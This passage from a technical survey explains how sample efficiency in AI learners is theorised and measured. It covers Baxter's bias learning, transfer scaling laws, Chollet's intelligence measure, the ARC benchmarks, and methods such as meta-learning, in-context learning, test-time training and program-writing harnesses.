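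No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to run and no general way to tell whether a program that has produced nothing yet ever will. A real system can only approximate the method, and it can use more computation to get more out of the same data.

The ideal also leaves open the choice of programming language, which affects the length of each program. For example, "colour the holes yellow" is short only in a language that already has a word for holes. This choice hardly matters with a lot of data, because changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but with three examples those bits could determine which rule the learner prefers.

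### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

A learner can also get its prior from experience. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives conditions under which this is sure to help. In Baxter's model, an environment Q supplies tasks at random, some kinds more often than others, and each task P supplies labelled examples. An ordinary learner picks a rule h from a fixed set H. Baxter's learner must first pick H from a family of possible sets, using m examples from each of n tasks.

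The model uses two measures of error. The error within a task, er_P(h), is how often rule h is wrong on new examples of task P. The error across tasks, er_Q(H), is the error of the best rule in H for each task, averaged over tasks drawn from Q. If the second error is low, H contains a good rule for most tasks from Q. Baxter proves that if n and m are both large enough, a set of rules that does well on the training tasks will do almost as well across the environment. If that set is also small, learning the next task will take few examples.

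For neural networks that learn a shared set of features across n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to a + b/n. Here a is the number needed if the right features are already known, and b reflects how many sets of features are possible. Suppose a = 10 and b = 1,000, and ignore constant factors. A learner with one task needs 1,010 examples of it. With ten tasks it needs 110 of each, and with a thousand tasks it needs only 11 of each. Total training data rises from 1,010 examples with one task to 11,000 with a thousand, so the learner uses more data overall in order to need less per task. Developers make the same trade when they pretrain a language model.

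In an experiment Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The new characters came from the same writing system, as the theory requires.

Even then, the guarantee only covers the average task. If the average error across tasks is 2%, up to a tenth of tasks could still have an error of 20% or more. If the new domain comes from a different source, the guarantee doesn't apply. H may contain no good rule for that domain, and then even unlimited examples won't help, because the learner can only choose rules from H.

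This may partly explain why models coped with Cangjie, which resembles another sample from the same source as older languages, but mostly failed at Brainfuck and Whitespace. Training on a wider range of tasks brings more domains within Q, but it usually requires a richer family of rules and therefore more training tasks. Even then, nobody can be sure beforehand that Q will include a particular new domain.

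### How much data pretraining replaces

Baxter's theorems do not give the value of pretraining for a real language model in a particular domain. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured it for Python in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models on Python from scratch. Others they first pretrained, either on ordinary text or on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, and then fine-tuned on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

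D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. With pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. With the mix of text and code, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is again 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, which is roughly 10,000 lines. The formula gives

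D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining has therefore replaced about 475 times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case from their measurements, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. For pretraining on a mix of text and code, the formula gives about 545 million characters of Python replaced.

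Both exponents are well below one, so returns diminish. Ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only about 1.5, while a model ten times larger multiplies it by 2.4. Larger models also need fewer data points in pretraining to reach the same performance, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

The models may have been partly recalling Python that was already in the pretraining text. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. To test whether recall explained this, Hernandez and colleagues mixed in another 0.3% of Python. If Python already in the text fully explained the performance, the effective amount of Python data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, which implies that the original text contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the benefit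 came from transfer rather than recall.

They also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, estimating that text pretraining alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python and that 300 characters of examples in the prompt would multiply this by 2.8. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge, because it goes far beyond the range they tested and treats the prompt examples as if they were fine-tuning data.

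The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, and they did not catch up even with 10 to 100 times as much data as a from-scratch model needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that the weights could no longer absorb new information well.

Later work supports the general idea more than the particular formula. Hernandez and colleagues expected transfer to depend on direction, so that one domain could help a second more than the second helps the first. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found this asymmetry between kinds of medical scan and used it to decide how much of each kind to train on. At one data budget, this gave an average loss (a measure of error) of 0.0451, compared with 0.0799 for a method that ignored transfer.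 *ATLAS* (2025), which models training on many human languages at once, likewise gives each language its own transfer weight.

The exponents have been less consistent across domains. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that pretraining helped larger models more, as it did with Python. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to six tasks that use recordings of the heart's electrical activity and found the opposite. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative on each, so smaller models saved proportionally more.

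In the same experiments, the exponent for fine-tuning data ranged from 0.42 to 2.59 and was highest on tasks close to the pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues had instead interpreted a low exponent as a sign that the task was close to the pretraining. They had also warned that their findings might not carry over to labelled data. The heart models learned from labelled diagnoses, whereas the Python models learned by predicting the next token.

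There is therefore no general set of constants for calculating how much adaptation data a new domain will need, so finding out requires a trial. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of the existing data before paying to collect more.

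## How can sample efficiency be measured?

A trial like this records how much data the learner had and how well it then did on new cases. Some measures of sample efficiency compare how well learners perform after the same amount of data, while others compare how much data they need to reach the same performance.

| Measure | What it counts | What it holds fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy after k examples | Correct answers on new cases | The number of examples |
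| Samples to a threshold | Examples or actions | The level of performance |
| Learning curve | Performance at several amounts of data | The task and the test cases |
| Score after a budget of interaction | Points or levels won | The number of actions allowed |
| Experience relative to a human newcomer | The system's actions compared with people's | The task and its goal |

### Fixing the examples or fixing the goal

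Accuracy after k examples is the easiest measure to obtain. In Lake and colleagues' handwriting test, k was one, and in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) it averages 3.3. The score can partly reflect knowledge the learner already had. On TriviaQA, for instance, GPT-3 scored only seven points higher with examples than without them. A score after k examples therefore means little without the score after zero. When k is small, the score also depends on which examples happen to be chosen, because three clear examples can teach more than three confusing ones. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, therefore prefer to average over many different training sets of the same size.

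Counting the samples needed to reach a threshold answers a practical question, such as how many labelled scans a hospital must pay for. The count can mislead if some training runs never reach the threshold. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), a study of how models learn algorithms, averages training time only over runs that reached 98% accuracy. By that average, a learner that succeeds quickly in one run out of ten looks better than one that always succeeds slightly later. The study also records the first time a run reaches the threshold, even if accuracy later falls. The same problems arise when researchers measure samples instead of training time, so they should also report the share of runs that succeeded.

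### Two learning curves that cross

The choice of threshold can also decide which learner wins. Here are invented results for two learners on the same test:

| Examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner A | 50% | 62% | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Learner B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 96% |

Learner A has a strong prior that is slightly wrong for the task, so it improves fast and then levels off. Learner B assumes less and needs more data to start improving. If the threshold is 70%, A needs 20 examples and B needs 100, so A is five times as efficient. If the threshold is 80%, A needs 200 and B still needs 100, so B is twice as efficient. At 90%, B needs 200 examples and A never reaches the threshold.

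If each curve is averaged into one number, the ranking can depend on which sample sizes are included. Over all seven sizes, A averages 71% and B 58%, but without the three smallest, A averages 79% and B 84%. Viering and Loog object that such an average treats all sample sizes as equally likely and hides any point where the curves cross.

Learning curves often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with little data, and decision trees did better with a lot. In another comparison, of logistic regression with naive Bayes, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) therefore recommends that benchmarks test learners at several sample sizes.

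Publishing the whole learning curve lets readers choose their own threshold, but the term "learning curve" can cause confusion. Many papers on neural networks use it for a plot of performance against the number of passes through the same data, which doesn't measure sample efficiency. Curves plotted against the number of training examples can also be too irregular to judge from a few points. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, collected such curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. They checked whether more data always helped and whether each addition helped less than the one before. About 14% of the curves clearly failed at least one of these checks, including 1.5% of those for decision trees and 27.9% of those for a simple neural network. Most of the methods were classical ones applied to tabular data, so these figures may not hold for large pretrained models.

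### A video model against a language model

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) plots learning curves for two pretrained models of similar size, the video generator CogVideoX1.5-5B and the language model Qwen3-4B. Both were given grid puzzles, as images for the video model and as text for the language model. The researchers left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights on between 3 and 5,000 examples of each puzzle. An answer counted only if the whole grid was correct.

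On four-by-four Sudoku, the video model reached 90% after 50 examples, whereas the language model needed 1,000. Comparing only final scores would miss this difference, because both models scored 96% after 5,000 examples. On mazes of 21 by 21 cells, the video model passed 90% with 100 examples and the language model with 5,000. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, scoring 56% against the video model's 22% after 1,000 examples. Acuaviva and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned some chess from text during pretraining.

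The curves crossed on one task, where the models had to predict how a row of black and white cells would change under a fixed rule, known as rule 8.

| Accuracy on rule 8 | Video model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 3 examples | 30 examples |
| 80% | 100 examples | 50 examples |
| 90% | 100 examples | 100 examples |
| 98% | 100 examples | 300 examples |

Acuaviva and colleagues used the 90% threshold for tasks of this kind, and the two models tie at that threshold. The training-set sizes they tested were far apart, so "100 examples" means that a model needed more than 50 and at most 100. The models also differ in architecture and in how they receive the puzzles, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the video model's advantage comes from pretraining on video.

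### When the learner has to act

In a game, the learner's own actions produce its data, so sample efficiency can be measured by giving every system the same number of actions and comparing their scores. Atari 100k does this with about two hours of play per game. Like accuracy after k examples, the result applies only to that budget. A large budget also lets a system succeed by trying almost everything.

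*ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) describes a trial competition in which two programs ranked differently on levels completed and on efficiency. Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions, while Fluxonian completed 5 levels in 11,890. But Fluxonian led by 8.0% to 6.7% on ARC Prize's score, which compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with the number people needed. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the games without any reasoning.

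Comparing a system with human newcomers also puts long and short games on one scale. Only first attempts count, because later ones would partly measure memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the two can differ. Suppose a player who knows the rules needs 50 actions to finish a level, a human newcomer needs 60, and an AI system needs 70. The system is 86% as efficient as the newcomer in total actions, but it used 20 actions to learn and the newcomer used 10. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest actions a player who already knows the game would need, so researchers could count the learning actions separately, but the official score combines them with the rest.

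### Chollet's formal measure

All these measures ignore what the learner knew beforehand and how far the task was from its training. Chollet's formal measure of intelligence tries to include both:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The average runs over the scope, the set of tasks chosen for judging the system. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of reaching that level. C is a curriculum, a possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

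The other three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). To add priors to experience, Chollet needs a common unit. He takes it from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Here the object is the solution to the task, which is itself a program. Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long.

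P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. If a solution takes 1,000 bits to write, but someone with access to the starting system would need only 800, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to P, so memorising a million recipes lowers a model's score on a grid puzzle only slightly.

E is the total relevant new information that the training data provide at each step. If the data supply 300 bits, E is 0.3. Repeating information doesn't increase E once a learner has absorbed it, but if a slow learner has to see the same information again, it adds to E again.

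Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution still missing given the starting system and the simplest program that performs perfectly on the training cases. If 500 of the solution's 1,000 bits are missing, GD is 0.5. Chollet describes GD as the share that the system and program explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.

The fraction for this system is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner with the same starting knowledge but an E of 0.8 has a fraction of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so it gets half the credit for the same skill. A system that could already do the task before training has a GD near zero and gets almost no credit, however well it performs.

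Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, this measure depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate these lengths to within a fixed margin. The measure also depends on the choice of programming language, which is a problem for Solomonoff induction too. In Gurevich's example, GD is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task moves from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest. Agreeing on one simple language would solve this problem, but the lengths would still be impossible to calculate. Gurevich concludes that the theory works as inspiration for Chollet's approach but not as its foundation, which seems fair for a formula meant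 to steer research.

### What practical tests use instead

Practical tests replace the terms of the formula with things a designer can control. The designer restricts the tasks to knowledge that every test-taker should have, instead of measuring P. Chollet takes this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic notions of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. For E, the test counts examples or actions instead of bits. For GD, the designer writes tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Chollet considers a comparison fair if the systems face the same tasks, must reach the same threshold and have similar priors.

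Chollet admitted that the original ARC falls short of this ideal. It does not measure how much generalisation each puzzle demands, and its scoring is all-or-nothing. No one had shown that success at the puzzles predicts success at anything else, either. Chollet proposed an interactive version in which the test-taker keeps requesting new cases of a puzzle and getting feedback until its answers are reliably right. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. Another proposal was to train a system on one game and measure how much practice it needs on variants that its developers have never seen.

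### Test material in the training data

A system trained on the test tasks will seem to need very few examples, and there is evidence that this has affected the first two ARC tests. The usual remedy is to keep the test tasks secret. *ARC-AGI-3* has 135 games, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of them private.

Keeping test tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. In 2019, Chollet relied on puzzles that were hard to generate automatically. By 2025, Moffitt had published a program that produces unlimited new examples of all 400 public training puzzles. Moffitt also describes another project that recombines existing puzzles into many thousands of variations. Private tasks therefore have to differ in kind from the public ones, which is why the Foundation gave the private games different mechanics.

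Secrecy also makes results harder to check. *Schema* (2026) tested its method on the 25 public games because the private ones are not available for general academic use, but *ARC-AGI-3* warns that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress toward AGI. The private games could also be exposed, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to its servers.

### Unequal priors

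When two learners start with different knowledge, the one that needs fewer examples may have had less to learn, as with the language model's advantage at chess. The usual remedy is to design tasks that don't depend on acquired knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* uses no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoids conventions such as green meaning "go".

However, this removes the knowledge only from the task. An adult who grew up with video games still brings useful habits, such as pressing each key to see what moves, and a language model has read about thousands of games. Chollet also concedes that psychologists do not know exactly which knowledge is innate. Another approach is to measure prior knowledge, as Hernandez and colleagues did by calculating effective data transferred. That requires training a second model from scratch for comparison, which would be very expensive for the largest models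 and has no equivalent for human test-takers.

### Free computing between samples

A system can also save samples by computing more, for example by going over the same data thousands of times or simulating a game internally before making a move. Since *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions, two systems that finish a game in 60 actions get the same score even if one run costs $2 and the other $2,000. Counting only actions is reasonable for measuring the use of data, since data can be scarce where computing is cheap, but the score is misleading if people take it as a measure of efficiency in general. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other resources that a test could count.

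ARC Prize plots each score against the cost of the run. But prices also reflect the cost of chips and the profit margins of AI companies, so the same computation can become cheaper without the system becoming more efficient. A person's thinking also has no obvious price. A full test of a leading model can also cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

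### Which humans?

Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. For the original ARC, Chollet relied on three people with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. The human reference for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so on hard levels the reference reflects the more successful participants.

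The choice of tasks can favour people too. *ARC-AGI-3* considered only games that at least two of the ten testers could finish. A test built this way will tend to leave out simple tasks that humans do poorly. Chollet's example is finding the longest route through a set of points, where people do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules.

The best remedy is to recruit people under controlled conditions and publish the full range of their results. ARC Prize had data from more than 1,200 online players of its preview games but did not use it for official scores, because some might have practised before logging in. But controlled studies are expensive, so the groups are small, and the *ARC-AGI-3* testers all came to one centre in San Francisco.

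Scores on different tests are also hard to compare because the tests use different references, so a score of 100 means something different on each. *VISTA* (2026) uses the *ARC-AGI-3* reference for one of its two sets of games and the median human score for the other. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar formula to a set of mazes with no human data. Its reference is 70% of the maximum number of steps allowed, which the paper acknowledges is not a calibrated human baseline.

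## How does a trained model pick up a new task from a few examples?

Two systems can learn a task from the same three examples in different ways and get the same score. One may adjust its weights, while the other writes a program and checks it against the examples. The method determines what the system uses to make up for having so little data, and whether it retains anything it learned about the task afterwards.

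### Training a network to learn quickly

Before large language models, researchers mostly pursued few-sample learning by training networks for it directly, an approach called meta-learning. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues trained an image classifier on many small tests. In each test, the network received one or a few labelled images from each of several categories, then had to label a new image from one of those categories. It turned every image into a list of numbers, compared the new image's list with those of the labelled images, and gave each labelled image a vote in proportion to its similarity. The comparison worked the same way for any category, so the network could handle new ones without changing its weights.

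Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) took a different approach in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, usually shortened to MAML. They looked for starting weights from which ordinary training works unusually fast. MAML has two loops. The inner loop copies the starting weights θ and takes one or a few training steps on a handful of examples from one task:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

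L is the error on those examples, ∇L is the direction of change that would increase the error fastest, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop measures the error of the adapted weights θ′ on other examples of the same task, repeats this for several tasks, and then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β∇Σ L(θ′)

The outer loop therefore scores the starting weights only by how well the network performs after adapting. In one experiment, each task was a wave with its own height and offset. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves learns something like their average, which fits none of them, and it adapts badly to a new one. A network trained with MAML could fit a new wave from five or ten points. On a standard image test with five categories and one example of each, where guessing gives 20%, MAML scored 48.7% and matching networks 43.6%.

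Much of this learning happened in the outer loop. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* that MAML did about as well when the inner loop changed only the network's last layer. The rest of the network already computed useful features, much like the shared features in Baxter's theory, so the inner loop only had to learn how to combine them from the few examples.

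Meta-learning of this kind needs somebody to supply thousands of related tasks. Pretraining on text provides such tasks without anyone designing them, because a web page may contain a price list, a table of translations or a set of solved exercises, and the model has to infer the pattern to predict the rest.

### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "cat red → red red cat", "dog blue → blue blue dog" and "owl green →". Most people would complete the last line with "green green owl". To do the same, a language model passes the prompt through its layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the final arrow, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it picks "green", it adds that token to the input and repeats the calculation. The rule exists only in the temporary numbers that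 the model computes from this prompt.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed induction heads as a mechanism for learning from text in the prompt. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head finds an earlier position that followed the same token as the current one, and makes the token there more likely to come next. If "Okafor" has followed "Ms" once, the next "Ms" makes "Okafor" more likely. In small models, these heads form during a short period early in training, just as the models become much better at using earlier text, and removing the heads weakens that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

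An induction head that simply matched arrows would get the owl wrong, because it would copy "red" or "blue", the words that followed the earlier arrows. The model has to match words by their role. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that match more loosely, but few-shot tasks seem to depend more on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that removing these heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads during training, so the copying mechanism may be a step toward a more abstract one.

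### Recognising a rule or learning one

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) explained in-context learning at a higher level in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their theory, a hidden concept, such as a subject or a format, shapes each document in the pretraining data. Predicting the rest of an obituary is easier once the model has worked out that it is an obituary. The same habit works on a prompt, whose examples are evidence about the concept behind them:

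p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. Suppose there are only two, a common one with a prior probability of 99% and a rare one with 1%, and each example is 20 times as likely under the rare concept. The probability of the rare concept rises to 17% after one example, 80% after two and 99% after three. A few examples are enough because the model only has to choose between concepts it already has. When Xie and colleagues tested small models on an artificial language, the models failed on prompts built from concepts missing from the training data.

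In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can do more than recognise familiar tasks if training is varied enough. Each task was defined by a hidden set of eight numbers. An output was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by one of these numbers, plus some random noise. The model had to predict outputs from a few examples. Models trained on too few tasks behaved as if the hidden numbers must be one of the sets seen in training. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, on the order of ten thousand, the models did about as well as a standard statistical method that works for any set.

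This is real learning of unseen tasks, but all the tasks came from one family, so the result has the same limit as Baxter's guarantee.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy on the training tasks and simplicity. Memorising the training tasks gives the best predictions on them, but the solution becomes more complicated as the number of tasks grows, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. Training on a wider variety of tasks therefore makes a model more likely to use the general method. Longer training can reverse this effect, because it gives the network enough time to learn the complicated solution.

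In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) built a 150-million-parameter model whose memory updates as it reads each example in the prompt, while its weights stay fixed. After training on ARC-style puzzles, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (the current name for Chollet's original ARC), at a cost of $0.0007 each.

They then generated new puzzles in which only one thing got harder. In one kind, the model had to sort bars by height, and the examples contained two to four bars. It sorted five bars almost perfectly, but got only 29 of 36 puzzles right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. In another kind, it had to extend a line to the edge of the grid. The examples covered distances of one to three cells, and the model got all 48 test cases right at distances up to eight.

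A model that has learned one rule as a general procedure can still learn another only over roughly the range it has seen. One well-chosen example can help a great deal. In a follow-up test, adding one example with eight bars raised the score on eight-bar puzzles from 0 to 13 out of 24. For puzzles about frames nested five deep, adding one example at that depth raised the score from 19 to 24 out of 24.

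### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the model's weights using the few examples of a task just before the model answers. Suppose a grid puzzle has three example pairs. In a common recipe, the software hides each pair's output in turn and trains the model to produce it from the other two pairs. Rotating and mirroring the whole puzzle gives eight versions of it, and so 24 exercises, and swapping the colours gives more. After a short period of training, usually on a small set of added weights, the model answers several versions of the real question, and the software picks the answer that comes up most consistently. The software then discards the added weights before starting the next puzzle.

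The 24 exercises add the designer's knowledge that rotating or recolouring a whole puzzle produces another valid puzzle, but they contain no new observations of the rule. Training on them also applies more computation to learning from the same three pairs.

Systems using this method led the ARC Prize competition in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the ARChitects won with 53.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a separate group from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on another hidden set, according to ARC Prize (2024). The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the winner, NVARC, as an extension of the ARChitects' system that relies heavily on synthetic training puzzles. NVARC scored 24.03% at about 20 cents per puzzle. It still adapted to each puzzle from a few pairs, but the total training data was growing.

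### Small networks with no pretraining

Other entrants used no pretraining. For each puzzle, Liao and Gu's CompressARC starts with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It has 76,000 parameters and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, in the spirit of Solomonoff induction. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, both stored as numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using the question, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, then uses the scratchpad to improve the draft. It can run this cycle up to 16 times.

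The repeated revision may not explain the score. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same result from an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture behind language models, without such a loop. The network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using about a thousand puzzles. The training data included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. During training, the network also learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which determines the rule it applies.

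mvakde then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 44% |
| No separate list of numbers for each puzzle | 24% |
| Grid positions coded in one dimension instead of three | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The last row matches CompressARC's score. More than half of the full system's success therefore depends on training on many puzzles together, presumably because the puzzles share concepts such as symmetry and counting. The middle rows show how much its success depends on how people chose to represent a grid.

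mvakde also calls the "7 million parameters" of the Tiny Recursive Model misleading, because training adjusts more than 100 million additional numbers that work more like a lookup table. This is a fair objection to the label, and it also shows a limitation of both systems. A network that stores a separate list of numbers for each puzzle can't attempt a new one until it has trained on that puzzle's examples, whereas the model in *BDH-CQ* just reads them.

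### Writing a program and checking it

A system can also write the rule down as a program. In the earlier puzzle, where pink rectangles gain a green border and their holes turn yellow, the system might first propose a program that draws the borders. It runs the program on the three example inputs and finds that only the cells inside the holes differ from the correct outputs. It revises the program to colour those cells, runs it again, and applies it to the test grid once all three outputs match. ARC Prize (2025) calls this repeated use of feedback to improve a program a refinement loop, and considers it the central theme of that year's progress.

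Early versions relied on generating many programs. In a June 2024 system listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle. It scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 and cost $40,000 to run. Six months later, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% for $2,900 with an evolutionary method that generated new programs from the best existing ones.

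Berman later switched from Python to plain English, because some rules are easier to describe than to code. As he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the system first writes 30 sets of instructions. A model follows each set on the example grids, and the software scores the results. If none is perfect, the system revises each of the best five separately. If that fails too, it shows the model five of the best together and has it write five new sets, for up to 40 in all. This version scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. With English instructions, however, a correct rule can fail the check because the model makes a mistake in following it.

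The search doesn't need a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two methods must solve partly different puzzles.

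More revision can make a model much more accurate, but it can also cost much more. ARC Prize verified a refinement loop by the company Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. A model's own reasoning can serve the same purpose as a refinement loop. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

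### Working out the rules of a game

The *ARC-AGI-3* games don't provide example pairs, so the system has to gather its own evidence by acting. This makes the harness more important, which is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program. The program serves as a world model, which predicts how the game will respond. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and decides which parts are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program for how those properties change with each action. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and if a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program or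 its list of objects. Once the program fits, the model uses it to plan a route to the goal, trying out moves without using any in the real game, and only then acts.

Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without Schema, Sol scored 13.33% on the same games. Games that scored below 80 were replayed with a stronger model or setting and the better score counted, which helped both Schema results but can't explain most of Sol's 82-point gain.

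It is less certain that the written world model accounts for the improvement. *VISTA* raised Claude Opus 5 from 40.68 to 100 on the public games by letting the model look back at exact images of everything it had seen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material that no longer fitted in its context window. So part of what harnesses add is memory, which means the model doesn't have to use actions to rediscover why it pressed a button.

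Strong models may also write the programs without being told to. Berman gave Claude Opus 5 little more than a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of the game. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model wrote 269 programs across the 25 games, including working simulators for nine of them, and scored 96.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with the same set-up and took about three times as many actions. ARC Prize reports a similar lesson from Tufa Labs, a competition team that used a much smaller model and found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse.

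The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) relies on written notes. It uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run offline on limited hardware. In each game, the agent forms a hypothesis about a rule and tests it with a short batch of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. These files remain when the model's input fills up and is cleared, so the agent doesn't test a rejected idea again. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs independently, and another reviews their solutions and revises the answers.

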